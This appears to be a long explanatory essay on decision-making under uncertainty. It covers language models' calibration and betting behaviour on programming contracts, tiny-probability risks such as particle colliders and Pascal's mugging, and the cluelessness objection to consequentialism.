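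Giving the models better probabilities did not have the expected effect. The researchers calculated how much each model should gain from learning the true probability of illness if its implied utilities stayed the same. The calculated gains had a slightly negative correlation with the actual ones (−0.26). When a prompt contained a probability, the models left fewer cases undecided, as if indecision had become worse. So information about the probabilities had changed the apparent utilities, which is the reverse of the failure in the small models. Giving a model a better forecast may therefore also change the rest of its decision-making.

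### Coherent and wrong

An agent can act exactly as its probabilities require and still do badly because those probabilities are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of contracts to write short programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The models could do half of the tasks, so a model that accepted every contract would make nothing on average, and one that accepted only the tasks it could do would average 50 cents per contract offered. Each model stated its chance of success before accepting or declining a contract.

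All the models overestimated their chances of success, even after repeated failures. But they nearly always accepted contracts when their stated probability of success was above some level and declined them when it was below. The researchers conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the estimates. The models lost money more through overconfidence than through bad decisions. On longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may estimate their chances more accurately.

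Some models learned to make a profit without becoming much more accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began declining about half of the contracts, although its stated probabilities fell only a little. For example, suppose a model assigns 90% to every task it can do and 70% to every task it can't. If it values each dollar equally and treats these probabilities as correct, it should accept any contract above 50%, so it accepts them all and makes nothing. If it sets the threshold at 80% instead, it accepts only the tasks it can do and makes the full 50 cents.

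Barkan and his co-authors interpret this caution as risk aversion. A model with a threshold of 80% would have to weigh a dollar lost four times as heavily as a dollar gained. But the same choices would come from a model that weighed gains and losses equally but discounted its own 70% estimate, and so did not act on the probabilities it stated. As with the farmer and her two seasons, the choices fit both accounts. Helzner's simulations confirm that this is a practical problem, since an observer who sees a realistic number of choices can learn little about an agent's beliefs and utilities separately.

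Coherence can therefore make an agent's decisions worse. If someone trained the cautious model to act strictly on its stated probabilities, valuing each dollar equally, it would lose its profit unless its estimates also improved. Consequentialists who define right acts by an agent's credences would have to call this an improvement. Defining right acts by evidential probability avoids that conclusion, which seems a good reason to prefer it.

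Some agents state inaccurate probabilities and also don't reliably act on them. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested three language models in games with hidden information, where researchers can calculate the correct probabilities. The models' stated probabilities were only 16–29% of the way from equal probabilities to the correct ones. Where their actions responded to the situation, two models followed their stated probabilities somewhat more often than chance, and the third did not.

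### Comparing people with machines

Smolin and Wilder say that people show all the same contradictions as language models, but they cite no studies. Experiments on people support much of this claim. They don't show whether people or models are more coherent, because people and models didn't do the same task in any of the studies here. Barkan and colleagues say they had no human results to compare with theirs, but they cite a study by Trent Cash and colleagues that used trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures. In that study, models were about as good as people, or better, at telling which questions they would get right.

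The closest available comparison between people and models uses two separate studies. People in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's games contradicted their own stated probabilities almost half the time, as did the worst of the small models given Yamin and colleagues' payoffs. But the people were choosing among three options, so they did clearly better than chance, while the worst models did not. The best of the six models, when allowed to reason first, contradicted themselves much less often than the people did, though on a simpler problem in which the prompt supplied all the payoffs. It is reasonable to expect today's strongest models to apply a stated probability to stated payoffs more reliably than most people do, but nobody seems to have tested this.

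Models have one clear practical advantage over people because they can give a probability in one conversation without ever being shown the payoffs. A person can't forget the stakes once she knows them, and asking her for a probability can change what she does next. With a model, the user can compare the probability with the threshold herself, which removes both failures and leaves only the accuracy of the estimate in question. People can get some of the same benefit by having someone who doesn't know the stakes estimate the risk. Someone other than the model should still supply the costs, because models report their own costs poorly. The college could ask the model for the student's risk before mentioning money, then calculate the threshold, 100 / 1,100, itself.

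## Very small probabilities of very large outcomes

A donor can fund one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 5 lives. The second will save a million lives with probability *p*, and otherwise nobody. If every life counts equally, the second is worth 1,000,000 × *p* lives, so the two are equally good when *p* is 5 in a million. She should choose the second if she estimates *p* at 10 in a million, because it would then save 10 lives on average, but the first if she estimates *p* at 1 in a million, because the second would then save only 1 life on average.

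Few people can tell these two probabilities apart. Forecasting scores barely differ between them, and distinguishing them from past outcomes would require records of hundreds of thousands of similar programmes.

The donor's difficulty comes from multiplying the probability by so many lives. An error of one percentage point would be excellent in a forecast about next month's politics, but here it changes the expected result by 10,000 lives, when the alternative saves 5. If the college made the same error when deciding whether to support a student, it would lose at most 11, when its options cost about 100 each. The higher the stakes, the smaller the probability the donor has to judge. If the gamble could save a billion lives, she would need to know whether *p* was above or below 5 in a billion.

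### When the calculation may be wrong

Some tiny probabilities come from careful scientific work, but Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an agent shouldn't take these at face value either. An expert who calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance has worked out its probability *if her argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability the agent needs is

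P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The first term is still about one in a billion, but the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that her argument is flawed.

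A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physics may do better, but physicists also make mistakes in their theories, models and arithmetic. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the reactions of one lithium isotope. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

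A flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than the expert thinks. That would be a fair objection if she had estimated 40%, but an estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall. Ord and his co-authors accept that their own argument may be flawed too, and show that this changes little. Even if there is a 90% chance that the expert's figure should stand, the average is 0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million, which is about one in ten million and still a hundred times her figure.

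The weak point is P(X | not A), since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If a flaw would leave the catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance instead of 1 in 1,000, the total is only two in a billion. This term is roughly the probability the agent would give the catastrophe if she had never heard the argument, so she still needs a prior. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is usually the hardest to estimate. But an agent who uses the expert's figure unchanged is also making an assumption, either that the argument can't be flawed or that a flaw wouldn't change the probability.

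### Particle colliders

The same paper applies the formula to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State would create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars, and they put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

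In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in an important safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to notice if it had not survived. After correcting for this, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit. The episode is evidence that P(not A) is high, but not that P(X | not A) is high.

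The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. This would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. Ord and his co-authors thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word. The collider has since run for years without harm, but that would have been very likely even if the risk had been 1 in 1,000.

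More arguments help if they can't all fail for the same reason. Three independent arguments, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, have only a 1 in a million chance of all being flawed. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments in the main study of black holes. The first was that any black holes would evaporate at once, and the last was that dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. But these arguments may share a weakness that nobody has noticed, as the cooling systems at Browns Ferry did. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That may be the right result of a calculation, but an agent who adopted it as their own probability would need extraordinary confidence in the physics behind it.

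### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers and offers a reward in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days, minus the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

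Pascal could have avoided this by refusing to assign the same probability to every promise. Earlier in the dialogue, he gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing back ten times the contents of the wallet, and a much lower chance of bringing back 2,000 times the contents. Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never disputes this reasoning. If Pascal had given the final promise less than one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, he would have kept his wallet.

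Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who named the problem, posed a harder version in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger threatens to kill an enormous number of people unless he gets five dollars. The number has a short description in arrow notation, 3↑↑↑↑3. One arrow stands for a power, so 3↑3 = 3³ = 27. Two arrows stand for a tower of powers, so 3↑↑3 = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, the tower is that many 3s high, and the fourth arrow makes the number larger still.

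Adding another arrow might lengthen the program that describes the threat by ten binary digits, making the threat about a thousand times less probable under Solomonoff's prior, but it multiplies the number of victims by a factor too large to write out in full. The stranger can therefore always add enough arrows to outweigh the agent's doubts. To refuse him on expected-utility grounds, she must justify giving his threat a probability smaller than one divided by the number of victims, and the chance that her reasoning is mistaken seems far larger than that.

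However, being fallible doesn't oblige her to take every strange claim seriously. If a lottery has ten million tickets and exactly one winner, someone who gave every ticket at least a one-in-a-million chance would have probabilities adding up to at least 10. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) applies the same point to the stranger's claim: an agent can't raise the probability of every incompatible story without the total going above 1. Some claims must therefore have very small probabilities, but she has no way to show that the stranger's is one of them, or how small its probability should be.

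The opposite possibility, that the stranger will kill the people only if she pays, does not fully cancel the threat. He has said what he will do, and people carry out their stated intentions at least slightly more often than they do the opposite. With enough lives at stake, even a difference of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ between the two probabilities would decide the matter. Ord and his co-authors use cancellation to answer someone afraid that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, since keeping hold of it seems just as likely to, but in that case there is no evidence in either direction.

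### Probabilities that fall as the stakes rise

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a reason for lowering the probability in proportion to the number of people the stranger claims to threaten. If the fates of X people depend on a single decision, at most one of them can be the person who makes it. Before considering any evidence about who she is, an agent should therefore give herself only about a 1 in X chance of being that person. The expected loss from the threat is then roughly X × 1/X = 1 life, whatever number the stranger names.

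This reply seems to make the agent impossible to convince. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰), then tears open the sky to prove his powers. To believe him, the agent would need evidence that is a googolplex times more likely if he is truthful than if he isn't, and no human experience provides evidence that strong. She would also have to reject a simple, well-confirmed theory of physics if it implied that her generation's choices could affect a googolplex of descendants.

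Her actions would be more sensible than her beliefs. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is telling the truth than if he is lying. Her probability rises from 1/X to a billion/X, and the offer is now worth about a billion lives, so she pays. Her decision depends on how good the evidence is and not on how many lives he promises. Yudkowsky is still uneasy about someone who pays while believing the promise is almost certainly false. If the sky opened, he would conclude his original probability had been wrong.

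Hanson's argument is about people whose fates depend on somebody else. Bostrom's Pascal expects the reward in his own lifetime, so the argument doesn't obviously apply to him, although Yudkowsky suggests that it could count events instead of people. An agent who wants evidential probabilities needs a reason of this kind to lower a probability, and can't lower it merely because the higher one leads to a choice she dislikes.

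In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) considers how far Pascal could protect himself by allowing for mistakes about his own expected utilities. As with the correction for the optimizer's curse, Pascal would need to know how common huge values really are. The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but concedes that assigning lower probabilities to higher stakes would still favour some long shots.

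A more general problem arises even without a mugger. Suppose an agent gives hypotheses the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and her act would be worth 4 if the first is true, 16 if the second is, 64 if the third is, and so on. They contribute 2 + 4 + 8 + … to the act's expected utility, which therefore has no finite value. If all her options contain such a series, she can't compare even two ordinary acts. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that priors of Solomonoff's kind have this effect for any unbounded utility function that a computer could calculate. Hanson's penalty doesn't solve the problem by itself, because infinitely many hypotheses worth one life each still add up to infinity, so *Pascal's Muggle* combines it with the penalty for complexity. De Blanc (2009) extends the result to choices between whole policies in *Convergence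 of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, and thinks the simplest remedy may be to bound utility.

### Limiting utility

Suppose the utility of a world with *n* happy lives is *n* / (*n* + 1 trillion). Utility rises with every life but never reaches 1. Starting from an empty world, no outcome can be worth more than about a trillion times the first life. An agent who could save 5 lives for certain would therefore turn down any gamble whose chance of success is below about 5 in a trillion. She needs no special theory about muggers, and her expected utilities are always finite.

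Limiting how good an outcome can be also has implausible implications in choices that don't involve muggers. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the limit, the agent has to prefer the first bet, giving up a chance of vastly more happy life to avoid the risk of one more second of misery. A limit on how bad things can get seems even less plausible, since the millionth year of torture is no better than the first.

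The value of an act also comes to depend on what has happened elsewhere. With the formula above, a further life in a world that already has 99 trillion is worth only a ten-thousandth as much as the first life in an empty one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that earlier generations covered up a terrible past. Put the chance of a cover-up at 1%. If the records are accurate, the world's total is 99 trillion lives, and if they are false it is close to zero. The citizens could choose a policy that does as much good as a million extra lives if the records are accurate, or one that does as much as 10,000 if they are false:

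- If the records are accurate: 0.99 × 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 99
- If they are false: 0.01 × 10,000 × 1 = 100

They should choose the second policy, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Limiting utility has therefore not stopped them from betting on an unlikely possibility. They must now also estimate the total value of the past, which an ordinary utilitarian could ignore because their choices don't affect it.

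### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Suppose the donor ignores any outcome with a probability below one in a million. Her gamble has a 10 in a million chance of saving a million lives, so she takes it. Then she learns that the people saved would all live in one of 20 regions, each equally likely. If she lists these as separate outcomes, each has a probability of 0.5 in a million. She ignores all 20 and chooses the sure thing, although the gamble is as good as before.

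In the experiments on wording, the way outcomes were divided biased people's estimates. If an agent ignores probabilities below a cut-off, the division also changes which act is right, even when every estimate is perfect. Always using the most detailed description doesn't solve this, because a fully described outcome nearly always has a minute probability. Jill would then have to ignore every particular way in which drug A might help John.

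Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best. The agent sets aside a good outcome only if her chance of doing *at least that well* is below the cut-off, and a bad outcome only if her chance of doing at least that badly is below it. She uses these extreme outcomes only to break ties. The division into 20 regions no longer matters, because her chance of saving a million lives is 10 in a million however she divides it.

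But the repaired rule is very sensitive to small differences in probability near the cut-off. If the cut-off is 1 in 100,000, a chance just below it of saving 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of saving one. A probability of 1.1 in 100,000 can still justify giving up any certain benefit if the prize is large enough. So an agent who can't tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million may not know whether to ignore the gamble or stake everything on it. Cut-offs also lead agents to ignore small risks that add up. If the operators of 10,000 factories each disregard an independent one-in-two-million chance of disaster, there is about a 0.5% chance of at least one disaster.

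Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, offers an approach without a fixed cut-off. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. The donor's gamble doesn't dominate the sure thing when she considers them alone, because the sure thing is more likely to save at least one life. But if she cares about the total value of the world, she must also consider her great uncertainty about everything else that contributes to it. Tarsney shows that enough uncertainty of this kind makes many gambles with higher expected value dominant, though not those that depend on sufficiently small probabilities of extreme payoffs. This explains why an agent might follow expected value in ordinary cases and refuse the mugger. Applying the approach exactly would require her to describe her uncertainty about everything else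 in the world.

### When the probabilities are exact

With more evidence, the donor could learn whether her gamble has ten chances in a million or one, and independent checks could make a collider's safety argument more trustworthy. Neither would help in another case from Beckstead and Thomas, because the probabilities are given. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for a 0.1% cut in the probability of getting them, and keeps repeating the offer.

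| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them he has exchanged a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices must accept one of three awkward results. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any sure benefit for a chance, however small, of a large enough one. A *timid* theory sometimes permits refusing a larger payoff, no matter how much larger, to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of receiving one. A theory that avoids both must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

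Maximizing expected utility leads to reckless choices if utility has no limit and to timid ones if it does. A man whose utility for *n* years of life is *n* / (*n* + 1,000) would stop after six trades, with a 99.4% chance of a million years. Stopping there seems reasonable for one person's life, but it is harder to defend for a utilitarian choosing how many people to save, because the last person has as much to lose as the first.

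Unbounded utilities cause trouble even when every probability is exact and every prize is finite. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each prize contributes 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore better than any prize it can pay, and a winner would always rather give back her prize and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory leads to a similar gamble, given two modest assumptions about when one option is at least as good as another.

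They also suggest a partial defence of recklessness. People can't picture 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and anyone who received such an offer would wonder whether it was a trick or a hallucination. Some of the resistance to long shots may therefore be a sensible distrust of the stated probabilities, which people can't set aside even when told the numbers are exact. On this view, a consequentialist could accept all 50,000 of the devil's trades and still refuse to hand the mugger her wallet, but only if she had a reason to think the mugger's promise improbable enough.

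## Distant consequences and cluelessness

The donor who compared saving five lives for certain with a small chance of saving a million counted only the people her money would save. Those people would also have children, vote, burn fuel and invent things, and an act consequentialist has to count the effects of all that too. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that such distant effects leave consequentialists with almost no idea which acts are right.

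### Lenman's argument

Lenman imagines a bandit called Richard raiding a village in southern Germany a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. Richard kills nearly everyone but spares a pregnant woman, Angie, on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's decision to spare her eventually leads to the deaths of Hitler's victims.

Angie need not have been unusual in being an ancestor of Hitler. Shiller points out in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* that Hitler's family tree would have about 2¹⁰⁰ places in her generation, far more than the number of people then alive. The same people must therefore fill many of those places, and most people of that time who have any modern descendants are probably among his ancestors.

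MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Acts that change who is later born usually have vast effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many important acts change who is born, and a great many trivial acts lead to other acts that do.
3. The effects people can foresee are therefore a drop in the ocean of the actual effects.
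4. Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. If consequentialism is true, people can therefore hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly. They can't even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust.
6. But people do know that he acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

The second step may seem the most doubtful. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) supports it with the case of someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both then reach every later point on their journeys at a slightly different time, and delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are almost certain to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born and lives a different life, which changes who else is born. If the number of people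 whose identities changed in this way only doubled each generation, it would pass a billion after thirty generations.

### Ripples on a pond

J. J. C. Smart thought that consequentialists could normally ignore remote effects because they shrink towards zero, like the furthest ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. G. E. Moore had suggested something similar, more tentatively, in 1903. Greaves replies that the effects in her example don't shrink. Much of what one child does that another would not have done matters more than whether an old lady gets help on one occasion, and later generations contain more people who would not otherwise have existed than earlier ones do.

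Shiller defends a version of Smart's view, assuming that some events are genuinely a matter of chance. An act then changes the probabilities of many possible futures, and these changes may fade. Suppose one coin lands heads 98% of the time and another lands tails 98% of the time. Whenever a toss lands heads, the player tosses the heads-biased coin next, and whenever it lands tails, she tosses the tails-biased coin. The choice of first coin has a large effect on the second toss. But by the hundredth toss, the probability of heads is 50.8% if she began with the heads-biased coin and 49.2% if she began with the other. In the same way, sparing Angie may have made Hitler's birth possible without much changing the probability that somebody like him would come to power in the twentieth century.

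This is plausible for the broad course of history. But Shiller asks whether ordinary acts noticeably affect history, and he sets aside extremely small changes in probability. A consequentialist can't ignore such changes when enough lives are at stake, as in the donor's gamble. Shiller also allows that a few special acts do have a lasting effect on the direction of history.

### Whether the effects cancel out

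The good and bad distant effects of an act may not add up to roughly nothing, even if each effect is as likely to be good as bad. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent distant effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Their expected total is zero. But each effect has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent effects add up, so the total has a variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100.

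Suppose the act's foreseeable effects are worth +5 compared with doing nothing. The distant effects will total between −5 and +5 only about 4% of the time. In the other 96% of cases, they determine whether the act is better than doing nothing, and they are equally likely to favour acting or doing nothing. The act therefore turns out better than doing nothing about 52% of the time. With a million distant effects, the figure is 50.2%.

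When the number of unforeseeable effects rises from 10,000 to a million, the standard deviation of their total value grows from 100 to 1,000, while the foreseeable effects are still worth only 5. The idea that the unforeseeable effects cancel out is tempting because the standard deviation shrinks as a percentage of the number of effects, from 1% to 0.1%.

Greaves therefore accepts much of Lenman's conclusion. She agrees that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will have better actual consequences than another.

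Consequentialists who judge acts by their actual results could admit that people are widely ignorant of right and wrong. Slater, in a 2026 article in *The Journal of Ethics*, points out that this ignorance would not make the theory false, just as Bales's rule about shares is correct even though no investor can follow it. Slater adds that these consequentialists could still judge "closed scenarios", cases whose descriptions rule out vast effects, such as a choice made an hour before the world ends. He doubts that either reply will satisfy many people.

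In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dorsey (2012) compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world, and holds that it should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in that world. The comparison is too favourable to consequentialists, because most people think it very unlikely that they are dreaming or that a demon is deceiving them, whereas the distant effects of an act almost certainly outweigh the near ones.

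### Simple cluelessness

A consequentialist who judges acts by their expected results can accept the whole calculation above and still help the old lady. Suppose there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that helping her would lead to an extra dictator in the 22nd century and walking on would not. For every story in which this happens there is a mirror-image story, exactly as plausible, in which walking on leads to the dictator and helping doesn't. If the dictator would cost *D* units of utility, the two possibilities contribute

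−*D* / 1,000,000,000,000 + *D* / 1,000,000,000,000 = 0

to the difference in expected utility between the two acts, however large *D* is. Greaves describes cases like this as *simple* cluelessness. The distant effects drop out, and the foreseeable +5 keeps its full value even though the act has only a 52% chance of being the better one. (Jill was right to prescribe drug A when it had no chance at all of being the best.) The MIT handout makes a related point against Lenman's "drop in the ocean": a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

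Expected-utility consequentialism also correctly implies that Hitler acted wrongly, because he could foresee millions of deaths and had no reason to expect distant benefits that would make up for them.

Lenman had anticipated this reply and objected that it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives contradictory answers in cases like the cube factory. Greaves answers that those cases refute only an unrestricted version of the principle. Two mirror-image stories about an old lady resemble Jill's two bottles far more than they resemble the cubes, because they can be paired in an obvious way. She adds that doctors interpreting medical trials routinely start from a flat prior, so someone who gave up all such reasoning would have no grounds for following medical advice. Mason took a similar view in a 2004 article, holding that nobody can defend the principle independently but that abandoning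 it would mean abandoning practical rationality altogether.

Lenman also argues that choosing by expected results could be justified only by its leading to better actual results, and that nobody can know whether it does. As the handout suggests, this overlooks other grounds for adopting expected consequences as the criterion of rightness. Jackson, for example, adopted it on the grounds that a guide to action has to be present to the agent's mind.

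A different worry is that real cases are seldom exactly symmetrical. Lok Lam Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's simple cases do not stay simple. Perhaps old ladies tend to tell their grandchildren about the kindness of strangers, and research might show that this affects how the children behave. Helping an old lady would then have a systematic effect, with no corresponding opposite effect to offset it.

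As with the stranger who threatened an enormous number of people, even a tiny asymmetry could decide the matter. But someone who suspects an asymmetry without knowing its direction can still treat both directions as equally likely. If Jill learned that one of her bottles was more likely to be the cure, but not which one, she would still give each a probability of 0.5. Yim's argument is stronger once a person can name particular reasons, like the grandchildren, because those reasons don't come in matching pairs.

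### A charity that changes the population

Greaves calls cluelessness *complex* when an agent has some reasons to think one act's distant effects would be systematically better than another's, other reasons to think they would be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. In slides for a talk, she supposes that $3,000 saves the life of one child under five. Saving that life is worth about 60 *QALYs*, or quality-adjusted life-years, each equal to one year in full health.

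Evaluators count that benefit because they have good data on malaria. They leave out how the child's survival affects everyone else, and Greaves thinks those effects almost certainly add up to a gain or loss of more than 60 QALYs. The child will probably have children, which increases the population, but parents may also have fewer children when child mortality falls. A larger population might cause overcrowding, or it might bring benefits that a smaller one would miss. The charity could also affect wealth, which could in turn change the risk of human extinction. Citizens whose clinics depend on foreign donors might put less pressure on their own governments to provide health care.

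To see which probabilities a donor would need, take population alone and suppose that the knock-on effect is worth 600 QALYs, for better or worse. Let *q* be the probability that saving the child increases the population, and *r* the probability that a larger population is better on balance. Treat the two questions as independent, and suppose that a smaller population is better whenever a larger one is worse. The knock-on effect is then good if the population rises and that is good, or if it falls and that is good. Subtracting the probability of the bad combinations from the probability of the good ones gives (2*q* − 1)(2*r* − 1), so the donation's expected value in QALYs is

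60 + 600 × (2*q* − 1)(2*r* − 1)

| | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.3 | 156 | 60 | −36 |
| *q* = 0.7 | −36 | 60 | 156 |

If *q* is 0.7, the donation does good in expectation as long as *r* is above 0.375. If the knock-on effect is worth 6,000 QALYs instead of 600, *r* must be above 0.4875. As the distant effect grows, the well-measured 60 QALYs matter less to the decision, until it depends almost entirely on whether *r* is above or below one half.

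Demographers can at least study *q*, by comparing birth rates in places where child mortality has fallen. No comparable record exists for *r*. A donor would have to know how extra people affect economic growth, science and political stability over centuries. She would also have to decide whether adding happy people in itself makes the world better, which is a question about utility that forecasting cannot answer.

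Greaves argues that the principle of indifference does not support setting *r* at 0.5, the convenient value at which the population effect vanishes. The case for thinking the world overpopulated is not symmetric with the case for thinking it underpopulated, since the two rely on different facts and theories. No plausible rule requires someone to be exactly 50% confident of a claim whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

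### Whether other moral theories escape

Lenman offered cluelessness as a reason to reject consequentialism. Greaves thinks the problem is much wider, because consequences matter to some extent on any plausible moral theory, even if rights and promises matter too.

Rival theories do have one advantage. A theory that forbids murder whatever the results can condemn Hitler without forecasting anything, so Lenman's last two steps don't apply to it. But a moral theory's prohibitions usually leave several acts open to a donor choosing a charity or a government setting taxes, and its followers then have to compare results too.

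Giving distant effects less weight doesn't help much. If the donor gave them a hundredth of the weight of near ones, 6,000 distant QALYs would still count as much as the 60 for the child. To avoid the problem she would have to ignore distant effects entirely, but the Effective Altruism Forum post *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, which shares its title with Lenman's article, argues that nobody can plausibly deny that unseen consequences matter in principle. If she found out that her gift would cause a famine in 200 years, she would surely think this counted against it, and it's hard to see why the famine should matter only once she hears about it.

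A non-consequentialist could say instead that an act's consequences exclude other people's free choices and whatever follows from them, so Hitler's crimes were never consequences of Richard's mercy. The MIT handout considers whether consequentialists could say this too, but suggests that it may depart from the spirit of their theory. The reasons for relieving a famine don't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it, and someone who cares about results for their own sake has little reason to care who produced them. The proposal therefore fits some rival theories better than consequentialism, but it would have their followers ignore harms they may have helped to bring about.

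### Settling on a number

Orthodox Bayesians advise the donor to settle on probabilities for *q* and *r* and then calculate as usual. Greaves accepts that this may ultimately be correct. It at least gives the donor an answer, and she can't avoid choosing what to do with her money.

Another donor with the same evidence could just as reasonably settle on different numbers. With *q* at 0.7, a donor who puts *r* at 0.45 should give and one who puts it at 0.3 should not. If which act is right depends on the agent's credences, both donors act rightly, although each thinks the other's choice makes the world worse in expectation. If it depends on evidential probability, at least one of them has made a mistake, unless the evidence supports no particular value of *r*.

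Greaves compares the donor with Buridan's ass, which in the story starved between two equally good options because it had no reason to prefer either. Most people in its position would pick one without worrying. The donor may also have to choose arbitrarily, but she doesn't know that her options are equally good. The table includes both 156 and −36, and she has no idea which is closer to the truth.

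Yet people make choices like this all the time. Greaves lists choosing a degree, taking a job, having children and giving up caffeine, along with a government's decision to go to war. In each case there are serious considerations on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, but most people use their judgement and get on with their lives. She concludes that either would-be donors are too troubled by the arbitrariness or she has not yet found what really troubles them. The everyday cases show that someone can act sensibly without a compelling argument for her exact probabilities. Those probabilities may still be bad, and she can rarely check them, because she seldom learns how the option she rejected would have turned out.

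Some consequentialists would rather leave out the consequences they are clueless about. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, by Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, develops rules for doing this and presents them as alternatives to orthodox consequentialism. Leaving out population would return the donor's estimate to 60 QALYs, the same as setting *r* at 0.5.

### Fragile credences

Gregory Lewis agrees with Greaves that it is too glib to assign a few numbers and stop, but he argues in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that the donor should still have precise credences. He thinks her case is distinctive because these credences are *fragile*, meaning that more thought or evidence could easily change them, whereas the credences in simple cluelessness are *resilient*. For example, nobody could ever find out which way to move a hand to prevent hurricanes, so there is no point in trying.

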